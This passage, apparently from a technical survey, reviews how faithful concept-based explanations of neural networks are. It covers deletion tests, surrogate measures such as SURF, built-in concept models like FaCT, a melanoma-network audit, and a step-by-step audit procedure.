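FACE had the highest score every time, though its lead over CRAFT in the deletion test on faces was smaller than the standard deviation of CRAFT's score. It is less clear that the penalty produced these gains. In an appendix, Bhusal and colleagues report the divergence on ImageNet for a wide range of λ. It was 0.302 at every value tried from 10⁻²⁵, where the penalty is practically absent, to 10⁻⁵, then rose to 0.420 at 0.1 and 1.744 at 10⁵. Increasing the penalty should reduce the divergence, so the optimisation may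 not have worked as intended at high values of λ. They report better deletion and insertion scores at 10⁻⁵, but the divergence there was the same as with almost no penalty. Some of FACE's lead may therefore come from its different optimiser or starting values. The researchers also chose λ for each dataset partly by looking at the deletion and insertion scores.

### What a deletion test can get wrong

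A method can score well on deletion and insertion by putting most of a layer's information into one concept. For example, the first "concept" in a factorisation might be the average activation of all zebra photographs. Removing it would make accuracy collapse at the first step, and inserting it would restore much of the accuracy at once. Both scores would be excellent, but a user would learn only that the image looks like a zebra.

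Kumar and Ahuja also object that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that the altered activations may be unlike any that real pictures produce.

The earlier example of an unused concept illustrates both. The zebra logit equals the first activation, but the CAV for grass points along (0.6, 1.0). Removing the component along this CAV from a photograph's activations of (1, 1) leaves about (0.29, −0.18). The zebra logit falls from 1 to 0.29, so the test indicates that grass is important, although the network ignores it. The second activation is now negative, which is impossible in a layer that sets negative values to zero.

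The choice of baseline, the value that stands for an absent concept, can also change the ranking. Suppose a logit rises by 2 per unit of stripes and by 1 per unit of sky, and a photograph contains 2 units of stripes and 5 of sky. Setting each amount to zero lowers the logit by 4 for stripes and 5 for sky, so sky ranks first. If an average photograph contains 0.5 units of stripes and 4.5 of sky, setting the amounts to these averages lowers the logit by 3 for stripes and 0.5 for sky, so stripes rank first. Both calculations are correct, but the zero baseline measures a concept's total contribution, while the average baseline measures only the contribution of its difference from an average photograph.

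Existing tests remove concepts in very different ways. According to Kumar and Ahuja, ACE's test paints the concept's pixels grey, MCD's fills them in with plausible content, HU-MCD's uses a mask that helps the network ignore the missing region, and CRAFT's sets the concept's amount to zero. They cite research on pixel explanations showing that common baselines do not reliably remove a feature without affecting others. They also cite an attack that hid a model's dependence on an undesirable feature from the explanation by changing the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

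Kumar and Ahuja therefore reject deletion tests altogether. This seems too strong when the tests compare rankings of the same concepts in the same network with the same baseline. Every ranking is then tested with the same artificial activations, so a steeper fall in accuracy is some evidence for the ranking that caused it. Comparisons between methods that extract different concepts, as in the FACE experiments, are much weaker evidence, because the concepts also differ in how much information they contain.

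### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

An analyst can also check, without removing anything, whether the explanation contains enough to reproduce the network's output. This requires a surrogate, a function that predicts the logits from the concept amounts and importances. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be simple, because it stands for the calculation a reader must do in their head. It should also use every part of the explanation, including the importance scores, and the comparison should cover all classes, not only the predicted one.

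Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), uses a weighted sum. For class *i*,

*ŷ*ᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ *u*ᵢₖ

where *u*ᵢₖ is the amount of concept *k* in the picture and αᵢₖ is its importance for the class. For photograph B in the earlier example of stripes and grass, the surrogate predicts a zebra logit of 2, compared with the actual 2.4.

SURF reports two errors, averaged over the test pictures. The logit error is the mean absolute difference between the predicted and actual logits over all *C* classes:

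(1/*C*) Σᵢ |*y*ᵢ − *ŷ*ᵢ|

The probability error first converts both sets of logits into class probabilities and then takes half the sum of the differences:

½ Σᵢ |*p*ᵢ − *p̂*ᵢ|

This is the share of the probability that the surrogate assigns to the wrong classes. It is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two sets of probabilities do not overlap.

### A check with random explanations

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations whose order of quality they knew. The explanations were of a ResNet-50 that they had adapted to Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object. The "perfect" explanation gave each class a single concept, the direction of that class's weights in the last layer, with the length of the weight vector as its importance. The second kept these directions but replaced the importances with random numbers between 0 and 1. In the third, the directions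 were random too.

They compared SURF with the measures that accompanied ICE and ConceptSHAP. The table gives averages over ten random seeds. "Same top class" is how often the surrogate and the network predicted the same class.

| Measure | Result | Perfect | Random importances | All random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | Probability error | 0 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| | Same top class | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |
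| ICE's measure | Probability error | 0 | 0 | 0.882 |
| | Same top class | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | Probability error | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| | Same top class | 9.0% | 9.0% | 97.6% |

ICE's measure gave a perfect score to random importances because it never uses them and only runs the rebuilt activations through the last layer. With activations *a*, a concept direction *v* of length 1 and class weights |*w*|*v*, the rebuilt activations are (*v* · *a*)*v* and the logit is |*w*|(*v* · *a*), the same as the original logit, whatever importance the explanation reports. The measure can therefore test whether the concepts preserve the information, but not whether their importance scores are correct.

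ConceptSHAP's measure, which trains a small network to rebuild the activations, did worst on the perfect explanation and best on the fully random one. With 2,048 activations in the layer and only about a hundred classes, there are almost certainly weights that would reproduce every logit. The result for the perfect explanation therefore probably reflects failed training, which is a good reason to avoid a surrogate that needs training.

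SURF was the only measure to rank the three explanations correctly, but its perfect score was guaranteed because the "perfect" explanation is the last layer written in SURF's own form. The check shows that SURF responds to wrong importances. It also reveals a weakness, because with random importances the surrogate still chose the right class 97.5% of the time, although its probability error was almost as high as for a completely random explanation.

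The scale of the logits could explain much of this. If the network's logits for three classes are 8, 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of more than 99%. A surrogate that divided all three logits by 8 would keep them in the right order but give the first class a probability of only 54%, an error of 0.45. SURF therefore heavily penalises importances that are on the wrong scale, even when their ranking is useful.

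### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven extraction methods, with five concepts per class. One of them, CDISCO, finds its directions by singular value decomposition, a close relative of PCA. These are the results for the Caltech-101 network:

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
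| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

ICE's surrogate predicted the same class as the network 98.9% of the time, but it put 63% of the probability on the wrong classes. Its ranking of the other classes was nearly unrelated to the network's, with a rank correlation of 0.09, so the scale of its scores cannot be the only problem. Such an explanation would give an analyst little help in understanding why the network predicted zebra rather than horse.

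Sparse autoencoders also had the lowest errors in two other image networks, although their probability error rose to 0.567 in one of them, VGG11. MCD was better for a network that predicts facial attributes, where its surrogate agreed with the network on 96.6% of the attributes, compared with 81.9% for the sparse autoencoder.

The paper concludes that none of the existing methods is faithful, but it doesn't specify how much error is acceptable. In a test of predicting people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the network by 3.67 years on average, while the network was wrong by 5.14 years. Whether a difference of 3.67 years is acceptable depends on what the explanation is for.

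The benchmark's ranking is affected by the methods' importances being in different units. For ICE, Kumar and Ahuja used TCAV scores, which were never meant to be multiplied by concept amounts. For MCD and HU-MCD, they used the last layer's weights along each direction, which are already in the right units. A fairer comparison might rescale each method's importances first.

Second, most of the methods find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class, but SURF tests them on pictures of every class. Kumar and Ahuja believe this mismatch is one reason for the large errors. Testing on every class is fair if the explanation is meant to show why the network chose one class over another, but harsh if it is only meant to describe pictures of one class, such as zebras.

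Adding more concepts barely improved the faithfulness of CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, and sometimes reduced it. MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily with more concepts, then levelled off. HU-MCD was more faithful than MCD only when both had few concepts, whereas the original HU-MCD study had argued from a deletion test that it was more faithful in general.

Kumar and Ahuja acknowledge that SURF applies only to the last layer. The analyst could calculate exact contributions there without SURF, whereas explanations of earlier layers are harder to check.

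A surrogate can reproduce the network's output and still give importance to a concept the network doesn't use. If every test photograph contained equal amounts of stripes and grass, and the logit were twice the amount of stripes, a surrogate that gave both concepts an importance of 1 would have no error. It would be wrong only on photographs where the two amounts differed, such as one with stripes and no grass.

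### Editing the input

The most direct way to get such a photograph is to make one. Goyal and colleagues, whose coloured bars appeared earlier, defined the causal concept effect as

effect = E[*h* | do(concept present)] − E[*h* | do(concept absent)]

where E is the average over inputs. The "do" means that someone sets the concept and leaves everything else alone, instead of selecting inputs that happen to contain it. For example, the zebra logit might average 9 in photographs with grass and 5 in those without, because more of the first group contain zebras. If adding grass beneath the same animals raised the average only from 7.0 to 7.1, the causal effect of grass would be 0.1, not 4.

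Text is easier to edit than photographs because people can rewrite it without an image generator. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark of short restaurant reviews. People edited each review to change what it said about one aspect of the restaurant (food, service, noise or ambiance). Other people then rated the sentiment of the original and edited versions.

To score an explanation of a sentiment classifier, the analyst runs both versions of a review through the classifier and compares the actual change in output with the change the explanation predicted. This tests the agreement condition, using human edits as the interventions. Because the benchmark scores each pair separately, opposite effects in different reviews can't cancel out as they can in the average causal effect.

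Edited texts are realistic, which avoids the main problem with deleted activations. However, they are expensive to produce, and an editor who turns praise for the food into a complaint may also change the tone or length of the review. LIBERTy, the 2026 benchmark described earlier, replaces the human editors with a predefined causal model of which concepts influence which others. Changing one concept also changes the concepts that depend on it, and a language model then writes the new text. The true effects therefore follow from a known procedure, but they apply to texts that a language model wrote.

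Both benchmarks test predictions about the output, not about a particular layer. A method could do well by looking up how the classifier treated similar texts, without examining its activations. That may be enough for an auditor who wants to know whether changing a person's sex would change a decision, but a good score would not show that a CAV labelled "sex" represents sex.

### Planting the answer

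Researchers can also decide in advance what the network should rely on, as with the false captions, the red squares and the microscope lens in earlier sections. They then know a concept's role before they compute any explanation, which is never the case with ordinary photographs. They can also include concepts that should have no influence, to count false positives.

However, the researchers control only the training data, not what the network learns from it. A network trained on red squares may rely on them completely, partly or not at all. The experiments are strongest when this reliance is also measured, for example by comparing accuracy with and without the lens. This measurement covers only the output, so it can't be used to determine how an individual layer should treat the lens. In ICON's simulation, the researchers had to define the correct answer for each layer, and their choice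 favoured ICON.

When researchers set a network's weights by hand, they know exactly what it computes. Examples include the small network that adds *i*, *j* and *k*, and the "perfect" explanation in the SURF check, which copies the weights of a trained layer. Testing a measure on such cases can show that it is broken, as it did for ConceptSHAP's measure. But a measure that passes these tests may still fail on a trained network in which hundreds of concepts overlap. Planted shortcuts are also usually simpler than natural ones, so a method that finds a red square may miss a difference in staining.

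### Building the concepts into the network

If the network has to compute its output from the concepts, the explanation should have less room to differ from the computation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues built FaCT on this idea. They insert a sparse autoencoder into an image network and pass only its reconstruction to the later layers, so the logits depend entirely on the extracted concepts and are no longer affected by information the autoencoder fails to capture.

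The rest of the network consists of B-cos layers, which have no added constants. Each unit multiplies its weighted sum by a power of the cosine between its weights and its input. With weights *w* of length 1 and the power set to 1, the output is

(*w* · *x*) × |cos(*w*, *x*)|

For a given input, this is a weighted sum with adjusted weights. If *w* is (1, 0) and *x* is (3, 4), the cosine is 0.6 and the output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, the same as a weighted sum with weights (0.6, 0). Several such layers in a row also reduce to a weighted sum for each input, so the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit. In one photograph of a school bus, the concept "yellow" accounted for 4.3% of the logit.

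This reduces accuracy somewhat. On ImageNet, FaCT lost less than 3% compared with the B-cos networks it is based on. It also explains a new network, so it can't help an auditor examine one already in use.

Kumar and Ahuja write that merging the explanation with the model removes the need for faithfulness checks. This is true for contributions that add up to the output, but they do not necessarily predict what happens when someone removes a concept. In the example above, the second input contributes nothing to the output of 1.8. Setting it to zero changes the input to (3, 0), which raises the cosine to 1 and the output to 3. Because the weights depend on the input, removing something that contributes nothing can still change the output. Under Madsen and colleagues' definition, such an explanation would fail the agreement condition for removals at any tolerance below 1.2.

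Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted FaCT's concepts in order of their contributions and compared the fall in the logit and in accuracy with the fall under other rankings, including Sobol indices. Ranking by FaCT's own contributions produced the steepest fall, especially in earlier layers. In one layer, accuracy collapsed after only a few concepts were removed. Those concepts contributed to every decision, so they explain little about why the network chose one class over another. The researchers repeated the test leaving those concepts in place, and FaCT's ranking still did better than the others. All the rankings covered the same concepts in the same network, so this is a fairly good use of a deletion test.

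Steerling-8B, the language model of Madsen and colleagues, has a simpler final step, which adds up concept contributions and a residual that no concept explains. Because this step is linear, changing the amount of a concept there changes the logit by exactly the predicted amount. To explain the effect of input words, the researchers trained the model on texts with masked words, so that it is used to inputs with missing words.

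Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar open models, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. The arithmetic is exact, but we still have to check how much of the output lies in the residual and whether the concepts' names are right.

### Scoring faithfulness and consistency separately

A single score can hide the difference between an explanation that is correct and one that is only repeatable. *ConceptSMILE* reports correctness and repeatability separately. It audits how two systems respond to three concepts in photographs of the retina: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. The researchers took ten images from each of four datasets, divided each image into about seven regions and blacked out 50 different combinations of regions per image.

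The faithfulness score is the correlation between how strongly an alteration affects the regions relevant to a concept and how much the system's response to that concept changes. The consistency score is how much the concept's importance varies across repeated analyses of the same unaltered image.

Repeatability and faithfulness can differ sharply. For the optic disc in the ODIR5K dataset, the segmentation system's importance had a standard deviation of only about 0.00001 across repeated runs, but its faithfulness correlation was 0.31 and not significant (*p* = 0.12). For blood vessels in the IDRiD dataset, the vision-language system's importance had a much larger standard deviation, 0.012, but its correlation was 0.71 and highly significant. An auditor who checked only repeatability would have preferred the first explanation.

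The audit also fits a surrogate that predicts the system's responses from which regions are blackened. For the optic disc in ODIR5K, the surrogate explained 82% of the variance in the responses. So a surrogate can fit well even when the responses are only weakly linked to the relevant regions.

These numbers may be unreliable. The reported standard deviation of the optic-disc correlation is zero, which would be surprising across ten images, so the correlation may come from a single image. Each image is divided into only seven regions, so blackening the optic disc also removes much of what surrounds it. A black patch is also as unnatural as a grey one.

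ConceptSMILE is also narrower than most of the other measures. It tests whether a system's response to "optic disc" depends on the part of the image that shows the disc, and it involves no diagnosis. A system could pass for all three concepts even if a separate network that grades the disease used none of them.

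## What can guidance drawn from repeated experiments establish?

Direct tests of faithfulness take a lot of work, and researchers disagree about most of them. Analysts who use CAVs rely on these tests less often than on published advice, such as testing several layers or averaging several runs. This advice comes from experiments that researchers repeated many times while changing one thing, so its value depends on what they changed and what they kept fixed.

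### From a hypothesis to a recommendation

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt (2020) argued that research on explanations relied too much on intuition, and that this had sometimes led to misleading conclusions. Leavitt encouraged researchers to develop their intuitions into clear hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

Nicolson and colleagues worked in this way. They named three properties of CAVs that could mislead an analyst and wrote a null hypothesis for each, that is, a default claim that experiments might refute:

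- CAVs for the same concept are consistent across layers.
- A CAV represents only the concept it is named after.
- A CAV cannot depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

To test the claim about position, they changed only where the objects appeared in the example pictures, and fitted 30 CAVs for each version so that one unusual draw of random pictures could not produce the result. The spatial norms followed the objects, which refuted the hypothesis. They therefore advise inspecting a CAV's spatial norms.

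The other two recommendations have a similar origin. Scores from different layers can contradict each other, so analysts should create CAVs for several layers. CAVs for different concepts can overlap, so analysts should check that related concepts are as similar or dissimilar as expected. They should also remember that a high score may come from this overlap.

All three hypotheses are universal claims, so one counterexample is enough to refute each. Refuting "CAVs are always consistent across layers" shows that inconsistency can occur, but not how often it does. The researchers built the counterexamples for entanglement and position themselves, by allowing only triangles to be red for the first and keeping objects on one side for the second. This is a sound way to show that a problem exists, and Nicolson and colleagues describe their aim as confirming when each property can occur. It does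 not show how often these properties occur in ordinary photographs.

For layers, the researchers did estimate how often marked disagreement occurs, finding it in 13 of 96 ImageNet cases. If these were independent cases drawn at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 22%. But the researchers chose the concepts and classes and tested them all in one trained network, so the true uncertainty is larger. The estimate may not apply at all to a network that analyzes medical scans.

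An analyst can justify a check that takes little effort without knowing exactly how often a problem occurs. The frequency matters more for deciding how far to trust the many results that nobody checked. Nicolson and colleagues reviewed papers in medical imaging and computer vision that used CAVs. Almost none had examined any of the three properties, and the few that had did so by creating CAVs in several layers. Nicolson and colleagues also name nine papers that could have benefited from a check for entanglement. Two of these, by Ramaswamy and colleagues and by Pfau and colleagues, had examined other weaknesses of concept explanations.

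### The melanoma audit

Nicolson and colleagues showed how to apply their advice by auditing a network that detects melanoma. They based the example on a 2023 study by Yan and colleagues, which had used CAVs in a single layer. That study's photographs are not public, so the auditors trained their own network, a ResNet-50, on a public collection. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.91, which means it scored a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen non-melanoma lesion 91% of the time.

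The audit covered 12 clinical concepts that experts had labelled, such as regular and irregular streaks. The researchers added three artefacts that the network might use as shortcuts: rulers, dark borders, and the dark corners that a circular aperture leaves in a photograph. For each concept, they used 70 pictures and fitted 30 CAVs, each with a different random seed for the negative pictures.

The CAVs for clinical concepts were at most 65% accurate with random negatives and at most 75% accurate with pictures without the sign as negatives. The CAVs for artefacts reached 80 to 90%, presumably because a ruler is much easier to recognise than an irregular streak.

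The TCAV scores for the clinical concepts nevertheless looked convincing. Many agreed across layers, whichever set of negative examples was used. Atypical and irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, while the scores for artefacts were often not significant. An analyst who had tested only for significance and agreement between layers could have reported that the network worked much like a human expert.

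Comparing related concepts changed this conclusion. CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, should have been less similar to each other than to other CAVs. With the "absent" negatives, they were often the most similar, so the researchers concluded that these CAVs did not represent the concepts they were named after. The CAVs with random negatives did not show this pattern, but they were too inaccurate to use. This left no clinical CAVs that could produce meaningful scores.

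The two CAVs for blood vessels had a similarity of only 0.11, but even this could matter. Suppose each vector is the sum of a shared part for "vessels visible" and a part at right angles to it that points in opposite directions for "regular" and "irregular". If we ignore noise, a similarity of 0.11 means that the shared part makes up about 55% of each vector's squared length, so a high score could come mainly from the presence of vessels. The low accuracy of these CAVs is further evidence against them. Nicolson and colleagues concentrated on CAVs with at least 90% accuracy in their experiments on Elements and ImageNet, and none of the clinical CAVs came close to that.

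The CAVs for artefacts were more suitable because they were accurate and their spatial norms were mostly where the researchers expected them. But the evidence that the network was sensitive to dark corners was weak, with large standard deviations, and the results for rulers conflicted across layers.

The audit shows that these CAVs cannot be used to determine whether the network ignores irregular streaks or blood vessels. It does not show that Yan and colleagues' conclusion was wrong, since they used different photographs and did not compute TCAV scores.

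### Recommendations and the errors they leave

Wenkmann and Garreau derived advice by varying the number of random pictures used to fit a CAV from 10 to 300. They fitted 50 CAVs at each number and repeated the procedure ten times. They also ran similar experiments on tables, text and models that combine images with text. The variance of the CAV was roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, so ten times as many examples left about a tenth of the variance.

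Inputs with a sensitivity near zero often kept the TCAV score from becoming more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend that an engineer who needs a stable direction, for example to correct a network, use the difference of means with as many random examples as possible. For an analyst who needs a stable score, they recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results. Schnoor and colleagues instead advise using all the examples to fit one CAV and replacing TCAV's yes-or-no count with their smooth score.

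Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, who trained the impostor probes, advise analysts to test what a CAV represents instead of relying on its accuracy. One of their tools is a map of the picture that shows which positions make the classifier respond. The value at position *p* is

*v*ₚ · *a*ₚ + *b*/*P*

where *v*ₚ and *a*ₚ are the CAV's weights and the activations at that position, *b* is the classifier's constant and *P* is the number of positions. The values add up to the total that the classifier uses for its decision. For "building", the map often highlighted an upper corner of the picture. The researchers suspect that the CAV used the corner to detect sky, and so to tell whether the photograph was taken outdoors. CAVs with the same weights at every position were much less likely to have this fault.

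In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in images and tested whether TCAV and other methods could reveal them. They recommend that an analyst name the suspected shortcut in advance and test it against the class it predicts.

| Advice | Experiment behind it | Error it guards against | Error it leaves |
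|---|---|---|---|
| Test several layers | Nicolson and colleagues scored the same concepts and classes in different layers | A conclusion that holds in only one layer | A wrong name, which can pass in every layer because the examples are the same |
| Compare CAVs for related concepts | Nicolson and colleagues varied how often red objects were triangles | Overlap with another concept on the list | Overlap with a concept nobody listed |
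| Inspect spatial norms | Nicolson and colleagues placed objects on one side of the image | A CAV that represents the concept in one place only | A CAV for something else that appears in the same places |
| Test what a CAV represents, not only its accuracy | Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained probes without any examples of the concept | A misleading name | A correctly named concept that the network does not use |
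| Average several runs | Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random pictures among different numbers of runs | Dependence on one draw of random pictures | Bias, including any that comes from the concept pictures |
| Fit one CAV to all the pictures and use a smooth score | Schnoor and colleagues refitted CAVs 250 times per setting on bird photographs | Large changes in the score when a sensitivity is near zero | Bias that comes from the concept pictures |
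| Shuffle labels instead of using a t-test | Pfau and colleagues paired concepts with classes to which they should not matter | False positives from underestimating the spread of scores | A high score for an entangled concept |
| Analyse correlated concepts together | Rane and colleagues simulated images with known influences | Importance given to a concept that is merely correlated | Too little importance for the weaker of two concepts that the network uses |
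| Name suspected shortcuts in advance | Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted shortcuts | Missing a visible shortcut that the other concepts do not reveal | Shortcuts that nobody suspects |

### What reruns can reveal

The disagreement about averaging runs comes from counting different errors. Let *T* be a score that varies from run to run, and let *t* be the correct value. The average squared error has two parts:

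E[(*T* − *t*)²] = (E[*T*] − *t*)² + Var(*T*)

The squared bias depends on how far the long-run average is from the correct value, and the variance measures how much the runs differ from one another.

A photograph with a positive true sensitivity should contribute 1 to the TCAV score. Suppose that a CAV fitted to all the available pictures gives this photograph a normally distributed sensitivity whose standard deviation equals its mean. The sensitivity is then positive in 84% of runs. If the analyst instead divides the pictures among four CAVs, the standard deviation for each CAV doubles, and each gives a positive sensitivity only 69% of the time.

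| | One CAV from all pictures | Average of four CAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected result | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Squared bias | 0.025 | 0.095 |
| Variance | 0.133 | 0.053 |
| Squared error | 0.159 | 0.149 |

Dividing the pictures reduces the variance by 60% but almost quadruples the squared bias, so the total error hardly changes. An analyst who repeated both procedures would see only the difference in variance, and so would prefer the average of four. Schnoor and colleagues prove that, under their model, one version of their smooth score has the same expected value as the average of several runs, and therefore the same bias, with no larger variance. They offer a sharper version for analysts who want the probability that the true sensitivity is positive.

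In this calculation, the correct value is the one that a CAV without sampling noise would give, but such a CAV can still point in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of an unused concept, the vector for grass also contained stripes, and its score was 1.0 in every run. If we take the neutral value of 0.5 as correct, the squared error is 0.25, all of it bias. More reruns with the same kind of pictures would not reveal this bias.

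Rerunning an experiment with new random pictures shows only part of the variance, because the concept pictures stay the same. If the claim is about a network design rather than one trained network, the experiment also has to be repeated on separately trained networks, as in the study of heart recordings, which used five.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that measuring this kind of variability is not enough. The title refers to a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people in social situations to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and other methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. It recommends testing a finding against explicit alternative accounts of what the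 network computes. In the grass example, one alternative is that the zebra logit depends only on stripes. Another hundred runs would not distinguish the two accounts, but an experiment could test whether adding grass without a zebra leaves the logit unchanged, as the alternative implies.

### What a passed check adds

A check can discredit an explanation that fails it, but passing does not confirm the explanation. How much support a pass provides depends on how often wrong explanations also pass.

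Suppose that 50 of 100 explanations are right, and that 45 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones pass a check. Of the 75 that pass, 60% are right, only slightly more than the original 50%. Of the 25 that fail, 80% are wrong. If all the wrong explanations were wrong because of entanglement, and the check were repetition with new random pictures, nearly all the wrong ones might pass, and passing would then be almost no evidence that an explanation is right.

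Passing tests in several layers does not necessarily provide independent pieces of evidence. If the tests in eight layers all use the same 70 pictures of irregular streaks, one fault in those pictures can affect all eight results. This may be why the clinical scores in the melanoma audit agreed so well across layers.

A failure removes the analyst's reason for believing a result, but the result may still be true. Contradictory scores in two layers may both be correct if the CAVs represent different aspects of the concept. A result that others cannot reproduce may be true by luck, as in the earlier watermark example.

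### Planted shortcuts and other networks

Experiments with planted shortcuts do bear on faithfulness, because the researchers can establish what the network relies on without using an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues worked with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to new images that the network had not assigned to that class:

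spurious score = share of these images that the network then assigns to the shortcut's class

They counted a network as relying on the shortcut if this score was above 0.85. As controls, they used networks that scored below 0.1 for all three shortcuts and all classes.

TCAV could reveal the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, but it had difficulty detecting the blur even then. It did not falsely indicate reliance in the control networks. When the researchers tested only the ordinary clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between the scores of the two kinds of network, so an analyst who had not thought of a hospital tag would have had no clear warning. The scores may still have differed, since a test with few concepts can easily miss a difference.

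In one study, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without an explanation, the median rating for a network that relied on a shortcut was 4. With TCAV, it was 3 among participants who knew nothing about possible shortcuts and 2 among those who had been warned, the only group to reject the network. The warned participants gave a sound network a 3, so TCAV helped them tell the two apart.

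These results justify the advice to name shortcuts in advance, at least for networks like the ones tested. Applying them to another network requires separate support. The researchers selected networks with scores above 0.85 or below 0.1, so the experiments do not show whether TCAV detects partial reliance on a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image networks and say it is unclear whether their findings apply to other kinds of data.

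The same problem affects conclusions from synthetic data. In Elements, every combination of properties has its own class, so an accurate network has to represent colour, shape and texture in a form that a linear step can use. A skin cancer network does not have to represent streaks or blood vessels separately to be accurate.

Some findings are easier to apply to other networks. Nicolson and colleagues' proof about layers applies to any smooth step between two layers, whatever the network is for. Wenkmann and Garreau support their result on variance with a proof and with experiments on several kinds of data and network, but they warn that the number of examples an analyst needs depends on the layer and the software, and should be worked out again for each new network. Variability is easier to measure than bias because an analyst can measure it directly on the network in question, while measuring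 bias requires a known answer, which is usually missing.

An auditor can make a test with a known answer more like the real case by planting a shortcut in the same domain. For the melanoma network, the auditor could train a copy on the same photographs with a ruler added to many of the melanomas, edit pictures to confirm that the copy relies on the ruler, and then apply the same CAV procedure. If the procedure missed the ruler in the copy, a negative result for the original network would be weak evidence that it ignores rulers. If the procedure found the ruler, the negative result would be more credible but still not certain, because the original might represent rulers differently.

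### The case for reproducibility

Wenkmann and Garreau argue that explanations are useful only if they are reproducible. They analyze stability, and they acknowledge that without known answers they cannot determine which method performs best. But the formula for expected squared error, squared bias plus variance, supports their point. Squared bias cannot be negative, so the variance is a lower limit for the total error, and an analyst can estimate the variance without knowing the correct answer.

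If repeated runs of an analysis on one network find that a concept favours the label in 60% of runs and opposes it in 40%, at least 40% of the runs are wrong, whichever answer is correct. The method is therefore unreliable, even if some of its results are true.

Screening for known problems is also worthwhile. Each published failure suggests a specific check, and an explanation that passes checks for sampling, layers, position and likely entanglements has fewer ways to be wrong. In the melanoma audit, screening stopped the researchers from drawing a plausible conclusion that their evidence did not support. However, screening covers only the failures somebody has thought of.

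### An audit in order

A sensible audit starts with the cheap steps, because any of them may show that the later ones are not worth running.

1. Write down the claim, including the network, class, concept and expected direction of the effect, and decide what result would count against it. This rules out choosing whichever layer or concept later gives the most appealing result.

2. Ask people who did not collect the examples to look through them. They can rule out obvious mistakes in the examples, such as the pairs for moral valence in which both texts expressed the concept.

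3. Fit the CAV and measure its accuracy on new pictures. If the accuracy is close to guessing, the auditor can rule out using this CAV. The layer may still encode the concept in a way that a flat boundary cannot capture.

4. Test what the CAV represents. Compare it with CAVs for related concepts, inspect its spatial norms, and apply it to pictures that show the usual surroundings without the concept, such as a stable without a horse. This can rule out the substitutes and entanglements that the auditor tests for.

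5. Try the method where the answer is known. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for "dog" across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Moving pictures of dogs along the CAV raised the output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, while most other classes stayed close to 50%. In several late layers, however, the dog breeds did not stand out. A check like this can rule out a CAV or layer that misses even an obvious relationship. The auditor should also analyse a copy of the network with random weights. If the copy gives a similar result, the original result is not evidence of anything the network learned.

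6. Repeat the analysis with new random pictures, then with a separately collected set of concept pictures, and then in other layers. Compare the scores with those from shuffled labels, and correct for the number of tests. This can rule out a result that depends on chance, on one set of pictures or on one layer. If the claim is about a network design, train the network again several times as well.

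7. Change the concept in the input and record the output. For the melanoma network, the auditor could add a ruler to photographs of lesions, and add a plain strip of the same size as a control. If neither changes the output, the auditor can rule out a large effect of adding rulers to those photographs. If only the ruler changes it, the auditor can rule out that the network ignores rulers, whatever the TCAV score was.
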